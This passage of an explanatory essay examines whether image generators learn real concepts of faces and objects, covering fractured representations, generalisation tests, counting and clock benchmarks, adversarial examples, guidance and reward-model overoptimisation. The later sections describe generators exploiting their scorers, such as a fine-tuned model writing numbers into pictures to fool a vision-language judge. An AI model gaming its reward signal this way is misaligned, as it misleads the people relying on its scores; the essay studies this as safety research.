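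A simpler case makes the difference clear. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, two of Kumar's co-authors on the earlier paper, built a small network by hand to compute

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Everything after this step receives the distance from the centre line, so it treats left and right alike. Changing one later weight turns the function into $k|x|$, which changes the slope on both sides at once. A network could also learn the two sides separately and produce the same V-shaped graph, but changing the slope symmetrically would then require coordinated changes to both halves.

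Kumar and colleagues tested the skull networks this way, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, they report, every weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. They chose the paper's examples to show both networks at their best, and also published the full set.

The researchers also tested whether the trained network would look tidy if they examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They looked at the main patterns of variation across neurons, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked fractured, while the evolved one continued to produce meaningful variations.

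They trace the difference to the order of learning. Symmetry appeared in the evolved skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished picture. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't explain the result, because in earlier research it produced bloated networks when it was used to reproduce a set target without people guiding it.

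Kumar and colleagues also suspect fracturing in a large image generator. When they asked GPT-4o for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, it succeeded every time, but when they asked for an ape doing the same, it failed in all three pictures. If the model had a single concept of an extra thumb, it should work for both. But a few pictures per prompt can't show how the network is organised, and the generator may just have had trouble drawing apes' hands.

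### Do small networks tell us about large ones?

Training a network to draw a single skull doesn't favor representing the mouth separately from the eyes, because neither ever changes. A face generator trains on tens of thousands of portraits, with open and closed mouths on heads at many angles. If its capacity is limited, it might fit these portraits better with one rule for mouths than with thousands of special cases.

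Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, then eight, then trillions, and suggest that it might eventually learn that all skulls are symmetrical. But they also think more examples might only improve the network's output while leaving it fractured inside, and they leave the experiment to future research. They don't claim that the result must hold for other designs. The sliding filters of a convolutional network, for instance, already build in some reuse. Kumar and colleagues argue that even if more examples help, data will always be scarce in unusual cases, and fracturing will do the most damage there.

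Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can find better-organised solutions, at least in small networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's wiring and retrained the other weights. Some neurons became symmetrical, though the network never matched the original. Repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and then continuing training worked better. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer patterns. The number of layers at which it worked best differed from picture to picture.

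Do and colleagues score a network by the share of its weights that they can disturb without making the picture unrecognisable to a vision-language model. Three standard pruning methods scored zero, while their own method always scored above zero. However, a weight that hardly affects the picture also counts towards the score, so the score partly measures robustness and can't distinguish a weight that neatly opens the mouth from one that does almost nothing.

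In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which also shares authors with the original paper, a second network learns to compress the first one's activations, and the first must draw its picture while keeping those activations easy to compress. With this extra requirement, gradient descent produced a butterfly network with much more regular neurons and almost the same output. But human breeders may matter more than these results imply. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports that when vision-language models did the breeding, one skull network was less fractured than the trained one but had no neat controls for the mouth or eyes.

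The two networks draw the skull equally well, but Lehman and Stanley showed that the difference between them matters when they have to learn something new. They trained each network to open the skull's mouth and close it again, using only the pixels around the mouth, and repeated this 30 times. The evolved network preserved the rest of the face, while the trained one gradually corrupted it. When the networks instead had to learn an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both deteriorated badly. The evolved network's advantage therefore depends on the new task fitting its existing organisation.

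Vision Banana learned several new tasks without getting worse at generating pictures, but it isn't a clear counterexample, because Gabeur and colleagues kept the original training data in the mixture. The model therefore kept practising its old task, while Lehman and Stanley's networks did not. A closer comparison would be to fine-tune a face generator only on mouths and then check whether the eyes it generates have changed.

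Chen and colleagues' results don't refute the fracture hypothesis either. They show that depth can be read from Stable Diffusion's activations and that changing those activations changes the picture, but a network could satisfy both conditions with several separate mechanisms for depth. The depth intervention worked better when Chen and colleagues changed all the self-attention layers. This might mean that the generator stores depth in several places, or only that later layers recalculate it from the picture. Their scores also compare only outlines and depth maps, so a shadow left behind when its object moved would not have counted as a mistake. A stricter test on a face would be to change the depth of the nose once and check whether its profile, its shading and its shadow on the cheek all change to match.

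## Do generators handle faces and scenes unlike those they were trained on?

A generator that represents the shape of a head and one that relies on thousands of separate correlations can draw the same portraits when users ask for heads like those in the training photographs. Unfamiliar requests reveal the difference. Suppose two video models were trained on balls rolling at speeds between 2.5 and 4. One has learned that a rolling ball keeps its speed, and the other copies the most similar training video. If the first frames of a new video show a ball rolling at 3, both models will continue it at 3. If the ball is rolling at 1.5, the first model will continue it at 1.5 and the second at 2.5.

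### New combinations and values outside the range

Some requests combine familiar things in a new way. A model trained on photographs that show hats only on men can draw a woman in a hat if it handles hats separately from the people wearing them. Other requests fall outside the range of the training photographs, such as a request for a head turned further than any they show. What the model has learned about head rotation must then stay correct at these larger angles.

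A model's approximation can work well within the range of its training data and fail outside it. When a head seen from far away turns by an angle $\theta$, the tip of the nose moves sideways in proportion to $\sin\theta$. For small angles, $\sin\theta$ almost equals $\theta$ in radians, so a model could do well with the simpler rule that the nose moves in proportion to the angle. At 20 degrees, this rule puts the nose 2 per cent too far out, which hardly anyone would notice. At 60 degrees, the error is 21 per cent.

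Outsiders seldom know what a commercial generator was trained on, so they can't be sure which requests are new to it. In the cleanest experiments, researchers therefore train small models from scratch on pictures drawn by a program.

### Small blue triangles and women in hats

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on pictures of a single circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. Each picture came with three digits, one for each property, instead of a written prompt. The training set had four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. A small blue triangle differs from each of these in at least two properties.

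The model learned to draw it anyway. After about 20 passes through the training data, it could draw blue shapes that differed from a training class in one property. The small blue triangle appeared around the 40th pass, quite suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by the fact that a picture is right only if every property is right. If a model has a chance $p$ of learning each of $n$ abilities at every step, the probability that it has learned them all after $t$ steps is

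$$P = \bigl(1 - (1 - p)^t\bigr)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance of having learned a single ability after 20 steps is 64 per cent, but the chance of having learned three is 26 per cent. After 60 steps, the chances are 95 and 87 per cent.

Success depended heavily on which combinations were in the training set. In another experiment, the only small shapes in the training set were triangles, and when the researchers asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. As in the tank story, the property the model was meant to learn always appeared with another one in the data. Fine-tuning on large blue triangles did not correct the mistake, and fine-tuning on small circles made the model forget combinations it had already learned.

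A model may also have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With plain prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. Strengthening the "blue" component inside the network worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, as did exaggerating the colour values in the prompt. Neither method worked earlier, so the interventions can't simply have supplied the answer.

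Both groups repeated their experiments on CelebA portraits. Okawa and colleagues varied sex, smiling and hair colour, and found that the order of learning only partly matched the order for simple shapes. Park and colleagues tested women in hats, a combination that the model had not seen in training. Plain prompts tended to produce women without hats even after two million training steps, but intervening on the model's activations produced women with hats. A failed prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model can't draw the picture, because it may have the ability but not connect the request to it.

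Incomplete captions can cause this problem. When Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from more and more captions of red triangles, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. Captions usually leave out whatever seems obvious, so few people would caption a photograph "red strawberry". Park and colleagues show a text-to-image generator producing a red strawberry when the prompt requested a yellow one.

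### Balls that change speed

The most informative experiments on values outside the training range use video, because a physical law gives an exact right answer. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) simulated balls that rolled, collided or fell, and trained video diffusion models on 30,000 to 3 million clips of them. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. They then measured the average difference between the balls' speeds in the generated clip and in the simulation.

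A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips of rolling balls, had an error of 0.012 on new clips within the trained range. That is close to perfect, since the simulator's own clips have an error of 0.010 on the same measure. For balls whose size or speed was outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. For a medium-sized model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

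The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulation, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and balls, which fell and hit one another. There are 70 ways to choose four kinds from eight, and the researchers held ten back for testing. When the largest model was trained on six of the other combinations, 67 per cent of its videos of the test combinations were physically implausible. When it was trained on all 60, the figure fell to 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for combinations it had seen. The larger training set also had ten times as many videos, so the greater variety may not explain all of the improvement.

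Results were mixed for speeds missing from the middle of the training range. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to speed up or slow down medium-speed balls until they resembled one of the two groups. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap, the model generated the missing speeds correctly.

The mistakes suggest that the models handle unfamiliar cases by imitating the closest training example. A model trained on speeds from 2.5 to 4 made slower balls speed up. When the researchers added mirror-image clips to the training data, so that balls also rolled from right to left, a slow ball sometimes turned round after the opening frames. Nothing in the physics could cause this turn, but the closest training example may have been a fast ball rolling the other way.

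Kang and colleagues tested which features a model relies on most when it judges how close a new scene is to its training examples. They trained one model only on red balls and blue squares. Given opening frames with a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square, and given a red square, it turned the square into a ball. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests. Similar tests showed that the model gave priority to colour, then size, speed and shape. Shape's last place is worrying for anyone who wants to know whether a generator has learned what a face is.

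These models had seen only simple moving shapes, while a person who correctly predicts how a slow ball moves has a lifetime of experience. The result shows that more clips of the same kind don't teach a model the law, but not what a generator learns from millions of varied films. Recent results for larger systems are also unfavourable. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that current video models do worse when one physical law sets the starting conditions for another than when a single law applies, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. *PhysWeep* (2026) tests whether released video generators also copy the nearest case, but measurable clips are hard to get. In 110 attempts to make one generator, LTX-Video, show a pendulum with a value outside the chosen range, only one clip passed the paper's checks.

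### Upside-down faces and unusual hands

People also have trouble with faces shown in unfamiliar ways. In *Faces from Fragments*, Krútilová showed 20 participants 13 faces reduced to patches of pure black and white. They reported a face in 94.4 per cent of the pictures when upright but only 73.2 per cent when upside down. The rate for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, fell from 100 to 38.5 per cent. This small pilot tested recognition, not generation, but it shows that difficulty with inverted faces doesn't prove that someone lacks the concept of a face.

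Drawing an upside-down face isn't a demanding test on its own either, since a program could draw an upright portrait and rotate it. The test is harder if the shadows must also be correct. If a person hangs upside down beneath a ceiling lamp, the chin is nearer the lamp than the forehead, so the shadow of the nose points towards the brow. In a rotated portrait of someone who was standing under the lamp, the shadow would point towards the mouth.

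At least some systems still have difficulty with unusual bodies and poses. *FineGRAIN* (2025) describes 27 ways in which six text-to-image models fail, including distorted limbs in scenes of movement, malformed fingers, and requests that are possible but unlikely. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats any generated hand with six or more fingers as a mistake, which is sensible for ordinary requests, though some people do have six fingers. A typical hand proves little, because a generator that always draws five fingers may have learned how hands are built or only what most photographs show. Asking for six fingers helps to distinguish these possibilities, as in Kumar and colleagues' requests for a man and an ape with an extra thumb.

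### A stated number of objects

Good generators can now reliably draw small numbers of objects. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025), GPT-4o drew exactly the requested number every time for one to three objects, 71 per cent of the time for five and 12.5 per cent for ten. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (August 2026), Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2 still lost points mainly because they drew the right kind of object in the wrong number.

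In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) asked nine systems for images of 1 to 100 objects. Their score is roughly one minus the relative error, so an image of 20 raccoons scores 0.8 if the prompt asked for 25. When prompts asked for a single kind of object, the best commercial system scored below 0.75 on requests for up to 25, and no system scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100. The test is harsh on current generators because the OpenAI images came from DALL·E 3 in early 2025 and half the prompts also asked for flaws such as blurring, merging or cropping.

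Crowding could cause some of the shortfall even in a system that tracks the number correctly. If a picture has room for $M$ distinguishable objects and the generator places $n$ of them at random, those that land in the same place merge, and the expected number left is

$$M\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{M}\right)^n\right].$$

If an image has room for 100 objects, crowding would remove an average of 0.4 objects from a request for 10 and 10.5 from a request for 50. Consistent with this, prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, while prompts for two other kinds of layout scored 0.31 and 0.32. But Wadhwa and colleagues point out that crowding can't explain why generators sometimes draw too many objects.

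The scores are uncertain because programs do most of the counting. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) compared one such program with people on images from Qwen-Image. The program gave the same count as people for 55 per cent of the images and missed 2.5 objects on average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, found that four ways of using AI judges all ranked two generators in the opposite order from people. People also agree less when more objects are requested. In *NumBench*, agreement between three human counters fell from 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects to 0.33 for those above 75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

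### Clocks at a requested time

Watches in advertisements usually show ten past ten, and image generators tend to draw them that way too. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) reports that four older open models placed both hands within 6 degrees of the correct positions for the requested time in fewer than 1 per cent of pictures.

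Newer systems vary widely. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Some prompts gave the times in digits, and others described where each hand should point. A final version of the prompt added a drawing of the three dials, which two of the models couldn't accept as input.

| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
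|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description and drawing | 75% | 2% |

The averages combine very different results. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly, so the best systems no longer fail this way, at least for these three times. Three other current models set every clock to 10:10, whether the prompt gave the time in digits, described the hands or mentioned no time at all. A clock counted as correct if its minute hand was no more than five minutes off. AI models read nearly all the dials, and Cazzaniga hadn't yet had a person check a sample of the readings they agreed on.

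One of the three models stuck at 10:10, MAI Image 2.5, got all nine pictures right when given the drawing. It could evidently place the hands correctly but not work out their positions from the written time. In an earlier trial, another model printed the three requested times in the watches' date windows and left the hands at 10:10. MAI Image 2.5's success with the drawing resembles the hidden abilities that Park and colleagues found, although a drawing provides more of the answer than an intervention on "blue" does. Incomplete captions may contribute to the bias toward 10:10, since people who describe a photograph of a watch seldom mention the time, but Cazzaniga did not test where the bias comes from.

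Extra training can supply the missing connection. Güzelant and colleagues left Stable Diffusion 2.1's original weights unchanged, added a small trainable part, and gave it the angles of the clock hands as numbers. Both hands were then within 6 degrees of their target angles in 63 to 78 per cent of pictures, depending on who or what read the clocks. The same method, applied to fractions of round objects such as pizzas, worked 84.9 per cent of the time on fractions missing from the training set, compared with 89.5 per cent overall. But the training angles ran from 5 to 360 degrees in steps of 5, so the new fractions almost certainly lay between familiar ones, and Kang and colleagues' models could also fill small gaps like these.

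### When the training data are secret

A correct clock from GPT 2.5 could mean that the model relates times to angles in general, or that OpenAI trained it on many clocks showing many times, and the published result doesn't show which. Clocks and hands are well-known failures, so developers have had good reason to work on them. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), for example, includes a long list of prompts for objects lying on their sides or upside down. Cazzaniga also couldn't see what the platforms did with a prompt before it reached the generator, and software that rewrote the prompt could be partly responsible for the results.

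A few training examples may be enough to change the result. In one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, adding about ten large blue circles to the training set let the model change the colour of other shapes. A training set of billions of pictures could easily contain ten examples of almost anything a tester thinks of.

A generator's errors are easier to interpret than its correct images. When it draws 10:10 after being asked for 6:50, it has fallen back on its default, which a tester can find by asking for a clock without giving a time. A tester can also change a familiar case in a way the developer is unlikely to have prepared for. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025) used this method to test whether models can read clocks. GPT-4.1 read ordinary dials correctly, which the paper attributes to more clocks in its training data, but it failed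 when the researchers distorted the dial or gave the hands thin shafts and arrowheads. An equivalent test for a generator would be to ask for a clock whose numerals run anticlockwise, with the hands set to 6:50. Such a test is most useful the first time, because developers can add the published examples to their next training set.

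## What happens when a system searches for the most face-like image?

Nate Soares's objection to Grace concerns the last of the six tests, a computer search for the image that a face scorer rates highest.

### Soares's objection

After Grace published her essay, Ronny Fernandez asked Soares on Twitter what he thought of it. On faces, Soares replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask it for the most face-like thing possible, the result won't look much like a human face.

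One commenter on Grace's essay thought this request was confused and wrote that a machine-learning researcher would take it to mean the most probable face in the generator's latent space. The numbers in a StyleGAN latent code come from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable code is all zeros. The commenter posted the picture that a version of StyleGAN2 makes from this code, which shows an ordinary human face.

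However, the most probable code need not give the most probable image, because a generator spreads some codes apart and squeezes others together. Suppose an "image" is a single number $x = e^z$, where $z$ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable code, $z = 0$, gives $x = 1$, but the probability density of $x$ is highest at $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. More importantly, Soares was asking about the image that a face scorer would rate highest. Neither calculation involves a scorer, so a central latent code doesn't tell us what that image looks like.

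Nobody in the exchange seems to have had a most face-like image for a face GAN. When a reader asked which GAN faces looked monstrous, the reply was that perhaps nobody knew what most strongly activates a face detector. A GAN's discriminator would also be a poor measure of how face-like an image is, because it learns only to separate photographs from its own generator's output. The best evidence comes from classifiers that recognise objects.

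### Sampling and searching

Grace's defenders reply that a diffusion model only samples faces. More training makes the faces more realistic, but the model never searches for the maximum of anything like "faceness". Grace's claim that learned models don't leave out important parts of a face can also be true even if every face classifier is easy to fool.

One defender added that a planning system could work in the same way. A diffusion model trained on courses of action would propose realistic plans, and a scorer would steer it towards those with good outcomes. If the scorer were weak, the system would fail differently from the way Soares described, much as an image model might produce a perfectly realistic corpse when the user had asked for a happy person. Developers would therefore need to keep improving the scorer along with the generator. The defender found the history of image models encouraging,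 because recognisers outperformed people long before generators could make realistic pictures.

Ege Erdil, who debated Grace's essay with Fernandez, replied that engineers avoid maximising a discriminator because they know it gives unrealistic images. He thought this showed the danger of connecting a powerful search to a scorer that is reliable only on familiar examples. Another commenter compared the problem to wanting an excellent essay. The most probable essay might be a single word, which is no use to someone who needs to recognise quality in essays unlike any they have read. A scorer has to be accurate on every image a search can reach, not just on the typical faces a generator has to produce.

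Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that an agent with values would search this way. He argues that people want good relationships but don't look for whatever would most strongly activate their concept of one, and would avoid such a search if they understood it. He also thinks searching for a maximum wastes effort, because the system has to protect its scorer from its own search. Others reply that a system that does search for the maximum would outcompete one that doesn't. Turner may be describing a safer design, but his argument doesn't make scorers any more reliable in systems that do maximise them.

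### The images that classifiers rate most highly

A search can use the same calculation as gradient descent, but hold the weights fixed and work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the score $s(x)$. The search then repeatedly moves the image $x$ a little in the direction that raises the score most,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x s(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) searched for high-scoring images in this way and also with evolutionary algorithms. They found images that people could not recognise but that classifiers assigned to everyday categories with near certainty. Some looked like static, and others were abstract patterns made by the same kind of evolved network that drew the Picbreeder skull. When the researchers retrained a classifier of handwritten digits to reject the images that had fooled it, they searched again and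 found more.

Part of the problem is how such classifiers express confidence. A typical classifier gives each category a raw score $z_k$ and converts the raw scores into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With 1,000 categories, a raw score of 12 for one and 0 for the rest gives that one a probability of 99.4 per cent. That probability shows only that the image fits the category much better than the other 999. A classifier with only two categories, faces and cars, could therefore give a striped pattern a very high probability of being a face just because the pattern is even less like a car.

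Researchers also use this kind of search to find out what a network responds to, a technique called feature visualisation. If they only maximise the response, they tend to get fine, noisy patterns. To get more legible pictures, they penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift the image slightly at each step to favour patterns that still produce a strong response when shifted. The results often contain recognisable parts, such as eyes or fur, repeated across a scene that makes no sense as a whole. The network has evidently learned something about these parts, but the pictures are legible partly because researchers restricted the search.

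These results support Soares's prediction for ordinary classifiers. They concern objects more than faces, but a face scorer trained the same way would probably have the same weakness.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

A search can also start from a photograph and raise its score with a change too small for people to notice, producing an adversarial example. This is less surprising given how many numbers make up a picture. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values. A simple scorer might multiply each value by a weight of $+w$ or $-w$ and add the results. If a search moves every value by a small amount $\delta$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $150{,}528\,\delta w$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\delta w \approx 388\,\delta w$. The search is therefore about 388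 times as effective as random noise of the same size, so a scorer that passes every test with random noise can still be easy to fool.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, points out that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others into giving the same wrong answer. This suggests that the network has not simply memorised quirks of its training set, since separately written programs seldom have the same bug.

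Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to predict an image's category but that small changes can reverse. They trained a model entirely on adversarial examples, with labels that would all look wrong to a person. For example, the training set might include birds altered so that a classifier mistakes them for bicycles, labelled "bicycle", and altered bicycles labelled "bird". The model still performed well on unaltered photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about the categories, even though people could not see it.

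These patterns are harder to dismiss than the cloudy sky in the tank story, because they are really connected to the category. For example, skin might produce a faint texture that every camera records and that almost nothing else produces. A scorer that relied on this texture would be right about nearly every photograph, but a search could then fill an image with the texture and leave out the nose.

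Another explanation is that networks learn boundaries only approximately, and that the errors are very hard to find by sampling. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to separate points on two spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But most axes of its learned boundary were wrong, so it would still misclassify some points on the spheres.

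A made-up case shows how this can happen. Take spheres in 500 dimensions, and a classifier that computes

$$q = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2$$

and assigns a point to the inner sphere if $q$ is below 1. To be right everywhere, it needs every $\alpha_i$ to lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Suppose half of them are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that every single one is wrong. For a random point on the inner sphere, the errors nearly cancel and $q$ is close to 0.8. On the outer sphere it is close to 1.35. Fewer than one random point in $10^{15}$ ends up on the wrong side. But a search for the inner-sphere point with the highest $q$ moves along one of the axes with $\alpha_i = 1.2$, where $q = 1.2$ and the classifier is wrong.

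### Training against the search

Madry and colleagues developed a standard way of making classifiers more reliable, called adversarial training. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the software first searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss $L$, a measure of its error. It then adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the changed image. The goal is

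$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Bigr],$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change.

To fool the trained classifier on handwritten digits, the search had to change the digits in ways that a person would notice too, and the changes looked little like noise. The search turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by removing part of its loop, and an 8 into a 3 by erasing part of its left side.

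Gaziv and colleagues found something similar in photographs. They trained classifiers to resist image changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that would alter the classification. Size here is the straight-line distance between two images, counting each colour value as a coordinate. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. The altered pictures also changed what people reported seeing when they looked for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of size 30 had no effect. The classifiers must therefore have used some of the same features as people. The result also shows that relatively small, targeted changes can alter human perception, so the image that a person's own visual system would rate most face-like may not be an ordinary face.

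Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used a single adversarially trained classifier to make pictures. They started with a blurry image drawn from a simple statistical model of the category and changed it to raise the category's score. This is the most direct reply to Soares, because maximising a classifier's score still produced recognisable images. But the search started close to the category and could move only a limited distance, so the best-scoring image it found near its starting point may be very different from the best-scoring image of all.

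Later work suggested that a classifier might not need adversarial training. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined predictions from several resolutions of a picture and several layers of a network. Searching for high scores then gave recognisable images, and the classifier also seemed to resist attacks. But later that year Zhang and colleagues showed that attacks designed for this classifier removed most of its apparent robustness. A search for high scores can evidently give recognisable images even when the classifier is vulnerable to a search designed to fool it.

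Madry and colleagues likewise acknowledged that other kinds of attack could still fool their models. Adversarial training also needs a rule for which changes the attacker may make and a correct label for the changed image. Both are easy to supply near a photograph, since a slightly altered face is still a face. A wider search has neither, because it can reach images far from any photograph. Somebody would have to judge each of those images separately, and there are far too many to do that.

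Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed about this in 2018. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent would always have strange exceptions that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought that classifying every slightly changed image correctly most likely just takes a larger network and more data, and that adversarial training would probably work once both were available. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that Christiano may be right. Those results count against the view that the exceptions can't be reduced, but Christiano's prediction was about small changes to natural images, while Soares's objection concerns a search that isn't limited to images close to natural ones.

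### Guidance in diffusion models

Image generators already combine a scorer with a model of typical images. In classifier guidance, the generator removes noise in steps as usual, but at each step the software also nudges the picture in the direction that raises a classifier's score for the requested category. Roughly speaking, this draws images from

$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^w,$$

where $p(x)$ is the generator's probability for the image, $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability that it shows $y$, and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance.

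Most text-to-image systems don't use a separate classifier. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's description and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$ for an image $x$ and a description $y$, so this difference can guide the image as a classifier would. Stronger guidance makes pictures follow the description more closely but also makes them less varied, and eventually the colours become garish and the details unnatural.

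The term $p(x)$ keeps the search close to typical images. Suppose nearly all of the generator's probability belongs to ordinary portraits, to which the classifier gives a score of 0.9. Fooling patterns have a total probability of one in a trillion and a score of 0.9999. A search for the highest score would choose a pattern straight away. Under guidance, the ratio of patterns to portraits is

$$10^{-12} \times \left(\frac{0.9999}{0.9}\right)^w,$$

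which stays below 1 until $w$ reaches about 262. With $w = 10$, the generator would still produce only about three patterns in a trillion images.

This protection is much weaker when the request is unusual. If the best realistic pictures score only 0.01 and the patterns score almost 1, each unit added to $w$ multiplies the ratio of patterns to realistic pictures by 100, and the two are equally common at $w = 6$. Faces are an easy case for guidance because a generator trained on photographs already gives realistic faces plenty of probability.

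### When more search makes the result worse

The simplest way to search with a generator is to produce $n$ samples and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that one generated portrait in 10,000 has a defect that earns it the top score. More search then makes a defective result more likely, even with the same generator and scorer. The best of 100 portraits will have the defect about 1 per cent of the time, the best of 10,000 will have it 63 per cent of the time, and the best of 50,000 will have it more than 99 per cent of the time.

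To measure how far such a search moves from ordinary samples, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's new probability and its old one. For best-of-$n$, the calculation needs only each sample's rank. Give every possible sample a rank $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its score. Ordinary samples have ranks spread evenly over this range, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ under this density is $-1/n$, so

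$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens to real quality as this distance grows. They worked with language models. People's judgements would have been too expensive to collect at this scale, so a large reward model stood in for them, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then searched for text that a smaller model scored highly and checked it with the large one. For best-of-$n$, quality followed the formula

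$$R = d(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where $R$ is the gain over an ordinary sample, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. At first the gain is roughly $a\,d$. The term $b\,d^2$ then grows faster, until further search makes the result worse. The table shows this for $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, values chosen for illustration.

| Samples | KL | $d$ | True gain $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
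| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

True quality peaks at about 150 samples. At about 24 million, the chosen sample is no better than one picked at random, even though its score has kept rising. In general, the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and the gain there is $a^2/4b$. A better scorer with $b = 0.125$ would double the highest gain to 2 and move the peak to 24 million samples. This fits the idea that a better scorer helps, but quality still falls eventually. The formula is a fit to measurements, so its predictions for very long searches are less certain, and Gao and colleagues did not test it on faces.

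Developers can also build the search into the generator by fine-tuning it to raise a scorer's number, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{s(x)/\beta}.$$

When $s(x)$ is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, this is the formula for guidance with $w = 1/\beta$. With no penalty, the ideal generator would produce only the highest-scoring image or images.

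Black and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an image generator with a vision-language model as the scorer. When they asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and the scorer wrongly gave these pictures high scores. A scorer's errors can therefore also lead to images that look fairly ordinary to a person.

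*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when that model supplies the system's training signal. The risk is smaller if the helper checks for something largely unrelated to what the system is optimising. The risk also depends on the system's abilities, including the computing power it can use to find an exploit. By this reasoning, a face scorer is safer as a final check on finished portraits than as the target of fine-tuning.

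### What staying close to typical images rules out

Choosing the best of $n$ samples can't make any outcome more than $n$ times as likely as before, because the outcome has to appear among the $n$ samples. With 150 samples, an image that the generator produces once in a million tries is chosen at most 0.015 per cent of the time. Both rare fooling images and rare excellent ones are therefore unlikely to be chosen, however highly they score.

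A limit on KL divergence only loosely restricts rare images, because KL is an average. A system that can change its probabilities freely could produce an image with a one-in-a-million chance under the original generator about a third of the time, while keeping the KL at 4, the value at the peak in the table. Two systems with the same KL divergence from the original generator can therefore differ greatly in how well they exclude fooling images.

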